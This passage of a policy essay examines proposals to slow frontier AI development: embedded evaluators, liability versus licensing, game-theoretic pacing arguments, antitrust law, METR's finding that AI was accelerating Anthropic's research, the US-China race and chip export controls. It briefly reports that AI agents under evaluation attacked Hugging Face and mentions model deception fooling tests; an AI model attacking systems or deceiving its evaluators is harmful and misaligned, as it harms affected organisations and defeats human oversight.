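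Even assuming that everyone involved means well, Karpf thinks the arrangement would fail. In September, he responded to Amodei's comparison with banking by arguing that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it and backs them with the threat of enormous fines. He expects evaluators without such backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He argues that evaluators would depend on the industry if AI companies' backers paid them competitive salaries, and that if they earned a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, they would eventually apply for the engineers' jobs.

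The November essay answers part of this concern, since the law it proposes would require embedded evaluators and let the government act on their findings. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework also included fines based on a company's worldwide revenue and rising with repeated violations. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a fine of 1 percent of annual revenue would be about $680 million.

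Karpf's purposes require legal force, but his own examples suggest that it isn't enough. The law required Enron to have an audit, and its auditor, Andersen, was a licensed firm that stood to lose everything if it approved false accounts. Andersen approved them anyway and collapsed. Enron also paid Andersen for consulting, which gave the firm a reason to keep its client happy. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and restricted auditors from moving into top finance jobs at those companies. Similar rules for AI evaluators would address the revolving door more directly than fines on developers would.

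Bank supervisors can also fail without being captured. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had the access and legal backing that Karpf wants and had identified many of the weaknesses, but they did not force the bank to fix them in time. An AI law could reduce this risk by specifying what must happen after a serious warning. For example, it could bar a company from expanding its use of the model until the evaluator is satisfied with the company's response.

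Making evaluators more independent of the AI industry makes it harder to guard against political abuse. Inspectors on government salaries would not depend on Anthropic, but they would answer to the administration that retaliated against it. Private evaluators are better protected from the White House but more exposed to industry pressure. Amodei would allow both. A law could require a government office and a licensed private evaluator to agree before officials block a model. That would make abuse harder, but either party, if captured or timid, could then keep a dangerous model in use.

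### Liability after harm

Many skeptics would avoid these difficulties by appointing no gatekeeper, letting companies release what they like and making them pay for any harm. Constantin reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to stop demanding an approval process that supersedes product liability, arguing that liability and market pressure already discipline them. Under this approach, no official has to predict whether a model is dangerous, because a court can look at what it did. The White House cannot hold up a rival's product, and the company, which knows most about its own model, has a financial reason to use that knowledge.

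Amodei's November proposal would keep liability alongside regulation, so he and Sacks disagree over whether lawsuits are enough. Amodei thinks they aren't, because he wants to prevent the worst harms and lawsuits mostly compensate people afterward. He also thinks one careless company could cause such harms even if every other company behaved well. Mowshowitz agrees that lawsuits aren't enough, saying the incentives "do not line up."

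The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks, and that it saves administrative costs because the courts deal only with harm that occurs. He thought regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or might escape a lawsuit. Douglas's argument about knowledge fits Shavell's case for liability, and Amodei's fears fit his case for regulation.

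An AI disaster might cost $500 billion, for example, while the company that caused it could pay only $150 billion, roughly the cash, short-term investments and credit that Anthropic had available in September. A precaution that lowered the chance of the disaster by one percentage point would be worth $5 billion to society but only $1.5 billion to the company, so the company would have no financial reason to spend $3 billion on it. The real gap would be smaller for a company as valuable as Anthropic, because its shareholders could also lose the rest of the business, and larger for a small developer with little to lose. Money also could not compensate anyone the disaster killed.

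Victims may also be unable to win. If criminals used a model in an anonymous cyberattack, nobody might ever learn which model it was. Under the standard Amodei favors, the injured person would also have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult in a field that has barely begun to define the term. The European Union has chosen a stricter rule that, from 9 December 2026, treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a person harmed by a defect need not prove carelessness. Even with this rule, the EU separately regulates the most powerful models under its AI Act.

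Skeptics who prefer liability to licensing could make it a better substitute by supporting strict liability in the United States and requiring developers to carry insurance. Insurers would then have to judge models before release. They would use much the same tests as a regulator and have the same trouble with deception, but they would have no power to silence a critic of the president. Insurers could not cover a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars, so insurance works best for serious but limited harms such as a data breach or a bad medical answer. For the disasters Amodei wants to prevent, evaluators' reports could at least make the threat of a lawsuit more effective, because a victim could use a warning the company ignored to prove carelessness, provided the company could not redact it.

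## Why Anthropic does not simply slow down alone

David Sacks, who prefers lawsuits to an approval process, also argued that companies can slow down if they think AI is advancing too fast. Constantin reports that within about a day of the September essay, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it." He said that they are the frontier and should go ahead and pace it, but stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval process.

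Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, still chairs the president's council of science advisers. On 14 September the conservative site Townhall took up his point in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, in which Bolt (2026) told the companies that they did not need Washington's permission to slow down. Reason ran a similar argument that day, titled "AI Executives Want International Regulation. They Could Just Slow Down Themselves." In it, Tosin Akintola wrote that Amodei wanted to slow his competitors' progress and noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all agreed with Amodei's essay. That makes the objection harder to answer, because if all of them want to slow down, it is unclear what is stopping them.

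Sacks and Akintola were responding to the September essay, before Anthropic had announced any delay. Akintola also criticized the November essay, but mainly for the power it would give the government and its effect on competition. The September argument has four steps:

1. No law prevents a company from slowing its own work.
2. Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so if they slow down, the frontier advances more slowly.
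3. A company that wants a slower frontier therefore needs neither a waiver nor an approval process.
4. If it asks for them anyway, it probably wants something else, such as protection from competitors.

Anthropic can delay its own models, but on its own it can delay the frontier only by about as much as its lead. Suppose it is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it waits six weeks, the world's most capable model arrives six weeks later. If it waits a year, that model arrives only three months later, because the rival builds it first, and Anthropic is then nine months behind. With leads as short as Amodei describes, one company can delay the frontier by weeks or months, but not by the extra year or two he wants.

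Sacks addressed two companies, and if both slowed down, they could delay frontier AI more than either could alone, at least until Google or another developer caught up. But his word "agree" could mean that each company decides separately or that they make an agreement with each other. Separate decisions would require each to trust the other to slow down too, while an agreement would raise the competition-law concerns that he told them to stop worrying about.

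### When both companies would rather slow down

In September Amodei blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone held back, but each does better individually by not doing so.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Companies A and B compete for business worth $100 billion. If they develop AI at the same speed, they split it equally. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets $80 billion. Racing also makes a disaster more likely, and each company that races adds $15 billion to each company's expected losses from lawsuits, lost customers and emergency shutdowns. The table shows each company's expected earnings in billions of dollars.

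| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 50, B 50 | A 5, B 65 |
| **A races** | A 65, B 5 | A 20, B 20 |

Companies A and B each earn $50 billion if both pace and $20 billion if both race, so both prefer pacing together. But if B paces, A can raise its earnings from $50 billion to $65 billion by racing. If B races, A earns $20 billion by racing and only $5 billion by pacing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race, and each earns $30 billion less than if both had paced.

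This answers the last step of Sacks's argument. A company in this position could, without a hidden motive, want everyone to slow down, refuse to do so alone, and ask for a rule that binds its rivals. However, a company that wanted a cartel would ask for the same rule.

The result holds because racing gains each company $30 billion in business and adds only $15 billion to its own expected losses. If the added losses were $40 billion, A would earn $50 billion by pacing alongside B and $40 billion by racing ahead. If B raced, A would lose $20 billion by pacing and $30 billion by racing. Slowing down would then be rational for A whether or not B did the same. It would also be rational if the added losses stayed at $15 billion but racing won only $10 billion in business, perhaps because customers and recruits prefer a careful company. Amodei's Race to the Top is supposed to work this way, by making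 caution less expensive.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, which resembles the case where racing adds $40 billion in losses. Critics can reasonably ask why his present fears are not reason enough to stop. The table counts only losses to the companies, but a public benefit corporation could also count harm to the public, which he thinks might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His best reply is that Anthropic's restraint prevents little of that harm if a rival would soon build the same model anyway. He may also think the world is safer if Anthropic leads than if a less careful company does. That belief is convenient for Anthropic, and every company in the race can believe the same about itself.

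### What a rule or a promise would change

A law can change the companies' incentives by punishing racing. In the original example, racing is worth $15 billion more than pacing to each company, whatever the other does. A guaranteed fine of $20 billion would therefore make pacing the better choice, but a $10 billion fine would not. If inspectors caught only half of violations, the fine would have to exceed $30 billion. A government that can block a model does not need such large fines, but it still has to find out about the model. A contract between the companies could have the same effect if a court would uphold it.

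Sometimes each company would pace if it were confident that the other would. Suppose customers and regulators punish a company that races while its rival is pacing, costing it $20 billion, but punish neither when both race. A company that races ahead would then earn $45 billion, less than the $50 billion it would earn if both paced, while a company that paces alone would still earn only $5 billion. Inspectors who could confirm that both companies were pacing might be enough, without fines. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's September plan would be most useful in this situation, while his November proposals are better suited to companies that would race even if they knew that their rivals were pacing.

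Rivals who meet repeatedly can also restrain each other without a law. If A races this year, B can stop pacing from next year on. In the original table, A would gain $15 billion once and then lose $30 billion in every later round, so it should keep pacing as long as it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. An ordinary business would easily meet that condition. But the restraint fails if A can race in secret for a long time, or if one round could decide the whole contest. Recursive self-improvement makes both more likely, because a company can use a powerful model internally without telling anyone and might gain a lead that no rival can close.

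Real companies also have options between racing and pacing, such as slowing down a little. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed some work without a law requiring it. The collective action problem therefore explains why a company acting alone would choose a short delay over a long one, but it does not excuse a company for doing nothing.

### What competition law forbids

The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that independently decides to delay its own model has made no agreement, so Sacks is right that it needs no waiver.

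An agreement to delay is much riskier. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or cut output, without asking whether they had good effects, and judge most others by their overall effect on competition. A pact to hold back better models could fall into either group. A safety defense is weak if it rests on the claim that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it said bidding would lead to unsafe work. The Court said such arguments should be made to Congress, which can exempt an industry from the law, as an antitrust waiver would.

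Governments have also pursued companies for agreeing to develop technology more slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A court might treat AI companies differently because they would be delaying a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that protected it, but their lawyers could not count on that.

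| What the companies do | Position under US competition law |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Lawful without a waiver |
| Rivals jointly ask Congress for safety rules | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| Rivals share security flaws or test methods | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Rivals agree when to train or release models | Serious legal risk without a waiver |
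| Each company obeys a law requiring a delay | Lawful without a waiver |

A statutory speed limit like the one Amodei proposed in November would need no antitrust waiver, because each company would be obeying the law separately. Companies would need one if they set limits among themselves, as in the September plan. Amodei wrote in September that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated or enabled their discussions. Erick Erickson, in The Patriot Post, took this as strong evidence for Sacks's position, reasoning that Amodei evidently knew the talks could break the law. But a company with honest intentions would want the government involved for the same reason.

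By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

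The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made an agreement, because competitors may lawfully reach the same decision independently. Praising an essay is weak evidence of an agreement about release dates. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is more specific, but admitting inspectors does not in itself slow anything down. The suit may well fail, but it shows that companies can face expensive litigation merely for discussing a slowdown in public. A Justice Department promise not to sue would not protect them from private plaintiffs.

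Companies have asked for more than protection from suits like this one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The headline indicates that the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. Suspicion of the request extends beyond the right. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose another way to organize safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Their criticism is strongest against a broad exemption, which could shelter agreements that have little to do with safety. Congress could instead permit only waiting periods and safety thresholds approved by a government agency, and exclude agreements on prices, customers and hiring.

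### METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up

On 5 November, eight weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR isn't sure how closely progress on them tracks broader abilities.

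The assessment uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in a single year. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. After considering its other evidence, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

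The evaluators guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that Anthropic was moving at twice its old rate but would have reached only about 1.2 times that rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors besides AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to.

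Some evidence suggests a smaller change. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished well. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

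News reports contrasted the finding with Amodei's calls to slow down. AP (2026) reported the acceleration "amid slowdown calls," and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) described it as happening "despite" them. The contrast describes the company fairly, but it doesn't show that Amodei broke a promise. METR's work ended on 29 October, so only about seven weeks of the year it measured came after his September essay, which had cited faster progress as a reason to slow down. A company would keep accelerating whether it was caught in a race it disliked or had no intention of slowing down.

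Commentators who worry about AI drew a more urgent conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In its stock market filing that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" this condition, but it has since confirmed that it did. Mowshowitz thought a simple extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away, and wanted Congress to subpoena what Anthropic knows. If they are right, a delay of a few weeks now could matter more than the same delay did two years ago, but it would still be far too short.

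### How much Anthropic's own restraint costs

Anthropic partly followed Sacks's advice on 30 November by announcing a delay of at least six weeks to its next model and a 14-day limit on using new models for capabilities research. It also asked for a law, which Sacks had told it not to.

The 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, for instance, Anthropic loses the equivalent of about three days of work at the old pace. The voluntary wait is much shorter than the proposed legal one, as the collective action argument predicts, since a company loses less ground by waiting when its rivals have to wait too. But a company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little would also choose a short period.

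The harshest criticism of the rule came from Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he took the September essay as an offer to slow down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed that to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of RSI from dangerous levels of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total at most 12 weeks. Lifland calls the November essay a step in the right direction, but he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible.

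The delay to the next model is a larger sacrifice. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of its lead. Anthropic would also lose the extra revenue that the new model would have earned in those weeks. It took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, so if the new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, the delay would cost nearly $800 million. The cost would be higher if customers left for a rival, and lower if Anthropic made up some of the time in later stages of training.

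*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the news, to close at $106.45. A skeptic could conclude, as *National Review*'s word "touted" implied, that the restraint was good publicity. But Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that the shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before. The rise may therefore have been partly a recovery, and it doesn't show how much the delay will cost.

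A shortage of computing power could also explain a delay. Anthropic had been buying expensive capacity under short-term contracts, and postponing a large training run would free chips for paying customers. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing, so the company may still be making good use of the chips. This is a reason to ask how it is using them, but not evidence that safety was a pretext. If Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, as Amodei says, the move fits his explanation better than it fits a chip shortage.

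Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic measured the delay against an internal schedule, so the public cannot tell a deliberate postponement from a project that was already late. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because outsiders would have to know when training finished, whether the model advanced the frontier, and whether a given experiment was meant to improve capabilities or safety, when many experiments could do both.

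Embedded evaluators could check these things if Anthropic gave them its training schedules and usage records. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion. The records would have helped show whether Anthropic was putting more of its resources into safety, and similar records could show what it did with the chips it freed in November.

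Anthropic could make its restraint more credible by announcing start dates and waiting periods in advance and letting evaluators report whether it kept to them. In January, it will decide whether to extend the delay. If it does so after a rival has released a stronger model, and while it has plenty of computing power itself, the decision would be hard to explain as a bid for publicity or the result of a chip shortage.

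## China, chipmakers and the cost of slowing down

A US law could keep American rivals from overtaking a company that slows down, but it could not make Chinese companies wait. Opponents of pacing often treat this as decisive. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain lasting economic and military power.
2. China will not slow down.
3. American rules bind only American companies.
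4. Pacing would therefore hand China the lead, and the power that comes with it.

President Trump has made the bluntest argument against slowing down. On 14 September, within days of Amodei's first essay, he telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put the call on speakerphone. Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would benefit only China, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Stanciuc reports that in Ireland the day before, Trump had said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also allowed that "we can put guardrails," so he was not ruling out every precaution.

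Other Republicans share the first premise. Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Banking Committee, told a hearing on 3 December that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that neither losing the race nor sitting it out was an option (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Amodei largely agrees with Scott about the stakes, which is one reason he rejects a halt. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks Amodei's September essay assumes too much. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. He doubts that the United States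 would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

The best answer to Bauschard is recursive self-improvement, which Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places at the center of the debate over US technology controls. If a model can build a much better successor, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. But Amodei thinks speed is most dangerous in this same situation, so even at its strongest, the race argument can't settle the matter alone.

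The second premise is mostly a guess, because nobody has found out what China would do if the United States offered an agreement to slow down. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in a footnote to the November essay. But a hotline is a much smaller commitment than an agreement to slow down, which neither country could easily verify.

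### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap depend on the measure. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* described the gap as effectively closed, because in March the best American model scored only 2.7 percent higher than the best Chinese one. Stanford's comparison is based on which of two answers users prefer, and users asking everyday questions may not notice that one model is much better at long programming tasks. Epoch combines many benchmarks, some very hard, so its figure is a better guide to the capabilities Amodei worries about.

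Both figures are already old. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that the company was quickly catching up to Anthropic and OpenAI with it. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and the new model scored 81 percent on a test of hacking ability, up from 33 percent for the previous model, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

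Other evidence suggests a larger American lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a seven-month lag covers as much progress as 14 months used to. Comparisons of public models also leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

Assuming the United States still leads China by seven months, how long it can slow down without losing that lead depends on whether the delay also slows China. If Chinese companies progress independently, each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. If they rely partly on copying American models, the delay slows them too, so the lead shrinks by less. The table shows how much of the lead would remain.

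| American delay | Remaining US lead if China is not delayed | Remaining US lead if China is delayed half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 5 months | 2 months | 4.5 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 5 months | 1 month |
| 24 months | China leads by 17 months | China leads by 5 months |

Lifland estimated that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would cause a delay of about two to five months. In September, Amodei hoped for a longer delay of an extra year or two. On these assumptions, the race argument fails against the speed limit, because the United States would stay ahead. The argument is much stronger against the longer slowdown, which Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The United States would stay ahead during that slowdown only if China slowed down as well or if the lead grew, so his September plan ended with international coordination.

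The speed limit would use up more of the lead if development got faster. Suppose a new generation of models takes two months in both countries, and a 60-day wait stretches the American cycle to four. A seven-month lead, worth three and a half generations at the two-month pace, would shrink by a quarter of a generation every month and disappear in 14 months. This assumes that Chinese companies have the chips to keep up a two-month cycle, which Amodei wants to prevent. Congress could also let the agency shorten the wait if the lead shrank, though Amodei mentions only lengthening it.

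### Protecting the lead with chip controls

Amodei responds to the race argument by saying that the lead leaves room for caution and that export controls can protect it. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* makes the case at more length. It argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient in frontier models, partly because of export controls that both parties have supported, and that the main task is not to waste this lead. This answers part of the third premise, because American law can slow Chinese companies by restricting what they buy, even though it cannot regulate how they train their models.

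Amodei supports three export bills, which Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, describes:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress, and allow it time for a review, before approving licenses to export sensitive chips to adversarial countries.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, to counter smuggling.
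- The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which would slow the growth of China's own chip industry.

All three bills passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee with substantial bipartisan support, and by September senators had included them in a package of amendments to the annual defense bill. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to remove them. It said the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets and called the 18-month review period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity." Anthropic left the group in protest.

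Many conservatives agree with Amodei on chips. The conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass back the bills. Scissors and Wong (2026), at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit. That criticism applies to the Trump administration, which has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China but rejects a slowdown because it says one would help China.

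By late November, many Republicans were signaling that tighter export controls could pass, possibly with enough votes to override a veto, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports strict AI rules, separated export controls from domestic regulation. She said that whatever Americans thought of such rules, she had met nobody in either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. A senator who opposes all five of Amodei's principles could therefore still vote for all of his export controls.

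Export controls work only if the chips stay out of China. At the same hearing, Scott cited reports that smugglers were diverting chips through other countries, and that Chinese developers were renting online access to advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Tracking could help find smuggled chips but would do little about rented ones, because they stay where their owners say they are.

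Distillation is another way around chip controls. A company can open ordinary paid accounts with an American developer, send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The training still requires chips, but it takes much less computing power than the stronger model needed to learn the same things. In July Anthropic warned that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by this method, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

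How much distillation helps Chinese developers is uncertain. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Anthropic's warning is awkward for Amodei, because a rapidly shrinking lead leaves less room for caution. But it also weakens the race argument, because a company that relies on copying can get close to the frontier but cannot pass it by copying alone. If American companies released stronger models later, their imitators would have to wait too. So the more China depends on distillation, the less of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down, at least until they manage to stop the copying. After that, a Chinese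 company would progress more slowly, but an American delay would no longer slow it further.

*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026) urges Congress to go further than the chip bills. Amodei's list goes further by adding measures on remote access, theft and distillation. His argument that the country has room to slow down depends on how well those measures are enforced. Congress could easily pass the domestic rules and the export controls at different times, and the critics would have a much better case if the domestic rules came first.

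### Jensen Huang's case for speed

Huang opposes both parts of Amodei's plan. At the Dreamforce technology conference in San Francisco on 15 September, he advised the industry to "run as fast as you can." Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown there the same day. Huang saw no need for new regulations. He said AI companies should wait to release a product until they know it is safe, and should stop begging the government to intervene. According to TechCrunch, Trump had telephoned Huang the day before, and Huang had promised not to let a slowdown happen.

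The two parts of Huang's advice are hard to combine, because finding out whether a model is safe takes time, and a company running as fast as it can has little to spare. Delaying a product's release also doesn't prevent a model from causing harm while the company uses it internally. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation at the time.

At the White House lunch on 29 September where executives agreed to the Accord, Huang and other technology leaders questioned Amodei about his public warnings. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest, according to unnamed people familiar with the exchange, cited in a Wall Street Journal report that Stan (2026) summarizes in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*. Huang accepts voluntary commitments, having helped win the AI companies' support for the Accord, but he objects to laws.

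Huang appeared before Congress twice in the week of the November essay, over a different matter. Committees in both chambers were investigating whether restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, including through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. They were also investigating Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and that the Senate Banking Committee held its public hearing two days later.

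*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) gave the senators three principles. The world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Open models matter to the country's freedom to innovate, and they help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety. Huang added that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply. He mentioned neither Amodei nor the November essay, and he took no position on testing models or limiting how fast they improve. His September remarks are therefore better evidence of his view of Amodei's proposals.

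In his prepared remarks for the House, Huang argued that if American suppliers have to leave China, the Chinese company Huawei will have a protected market in which to grow and set technical standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Like Scott and Amodei, Huang describes a race with China, but he means a race to supply chips, while they are mainly concerned with who has the best models. Selling to China might help Nvidia beat Huawei as a supplier while also helping China compete on models.

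The evidence on Huang's argument is mixed. Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200 chips its US licenses covered. China was apparently choosing to limit foreign chips, so lifting American controls might not win Nvidia the market. The restrictions also suggest that China expects its own chips to improve, as Huang warns. But Huang has also argued that Chinese products can now do much of what Nvidia's do. He told Scott under oath, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Chinese buyers evidently still want the chips that the controls deny them, and they would have little reason to smuggle them if Chinese products were close substitutes.

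### What Nvidia stands to gain

Huang's opposition to regulation deserves the same suspicion as Amodei's support for it. Nvidia had revenue of about $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, roughly 90 percent of it from data centers. A slowdown that cut those sales by 5 percent would have cost Nvidia almost $10 billion.

It is less clear whether Amodei's plan would reduce demand for chips. Parekh points out that a limit on computing power would reduce demand directly, whereas the capability thresholds Amodei prefers would not. A company waiting to use a new model for research could still use its chips to serve customers. Nvidia's interest in selling chips is a good reason to doubt Huang's claim that no new laws are necessary, but it does not show that he would lose much from Amodei's proposals.

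Huang's interest in China is almost entirely in future sales. H200 shipments to customers based there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July. But in May 2025 Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, nearly a quarter of Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year that ended the following January. Warren accused him of lobbying to remove export restrictions from last year's defense bill and winning another year without them, according to a transcript in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*. Nvidia's entire lobbying budget for 2025 was almost $5 million, about a ten-thousandth of Huang's estimate for the Chinese market.

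Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the export controls it supports. They weaken its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers at a time when Anthropic is paying high prices for short-term computing power. Amodei and Huang would each probably hold his current position on chips even if it were wrong, so legislators should give more weight to what inspectors find in Asian data centers than to either man's opinion.

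### Why open-weight developers fear a block before release

Developers of open-weight models have a different reason to worry about Amodei's outline. They cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. An official could approve a closed model with conditions and change them later, but would have to judge every later use of an open model in advance. Officials also have an incentive to refuse approval, because the public would blame them for approving a model that helped a terrorist, while few people would notice if a useful model was never released.

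A capability threshold that only delays a closed developer could permanently stop an open-weight developer. This would also affect startups and universities, because many of them modify open models they could not afford to train, or run them on their own machines to keep their data private.

Amodei denied in July that Anthropic had lobbied to ban open-weight models, Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*. But his November outline could effectively ban them at the frontier without mentioning open weights. Curi also notes that Anthropic was the only major company not to directly sign a letter supporting open-weight models that month.

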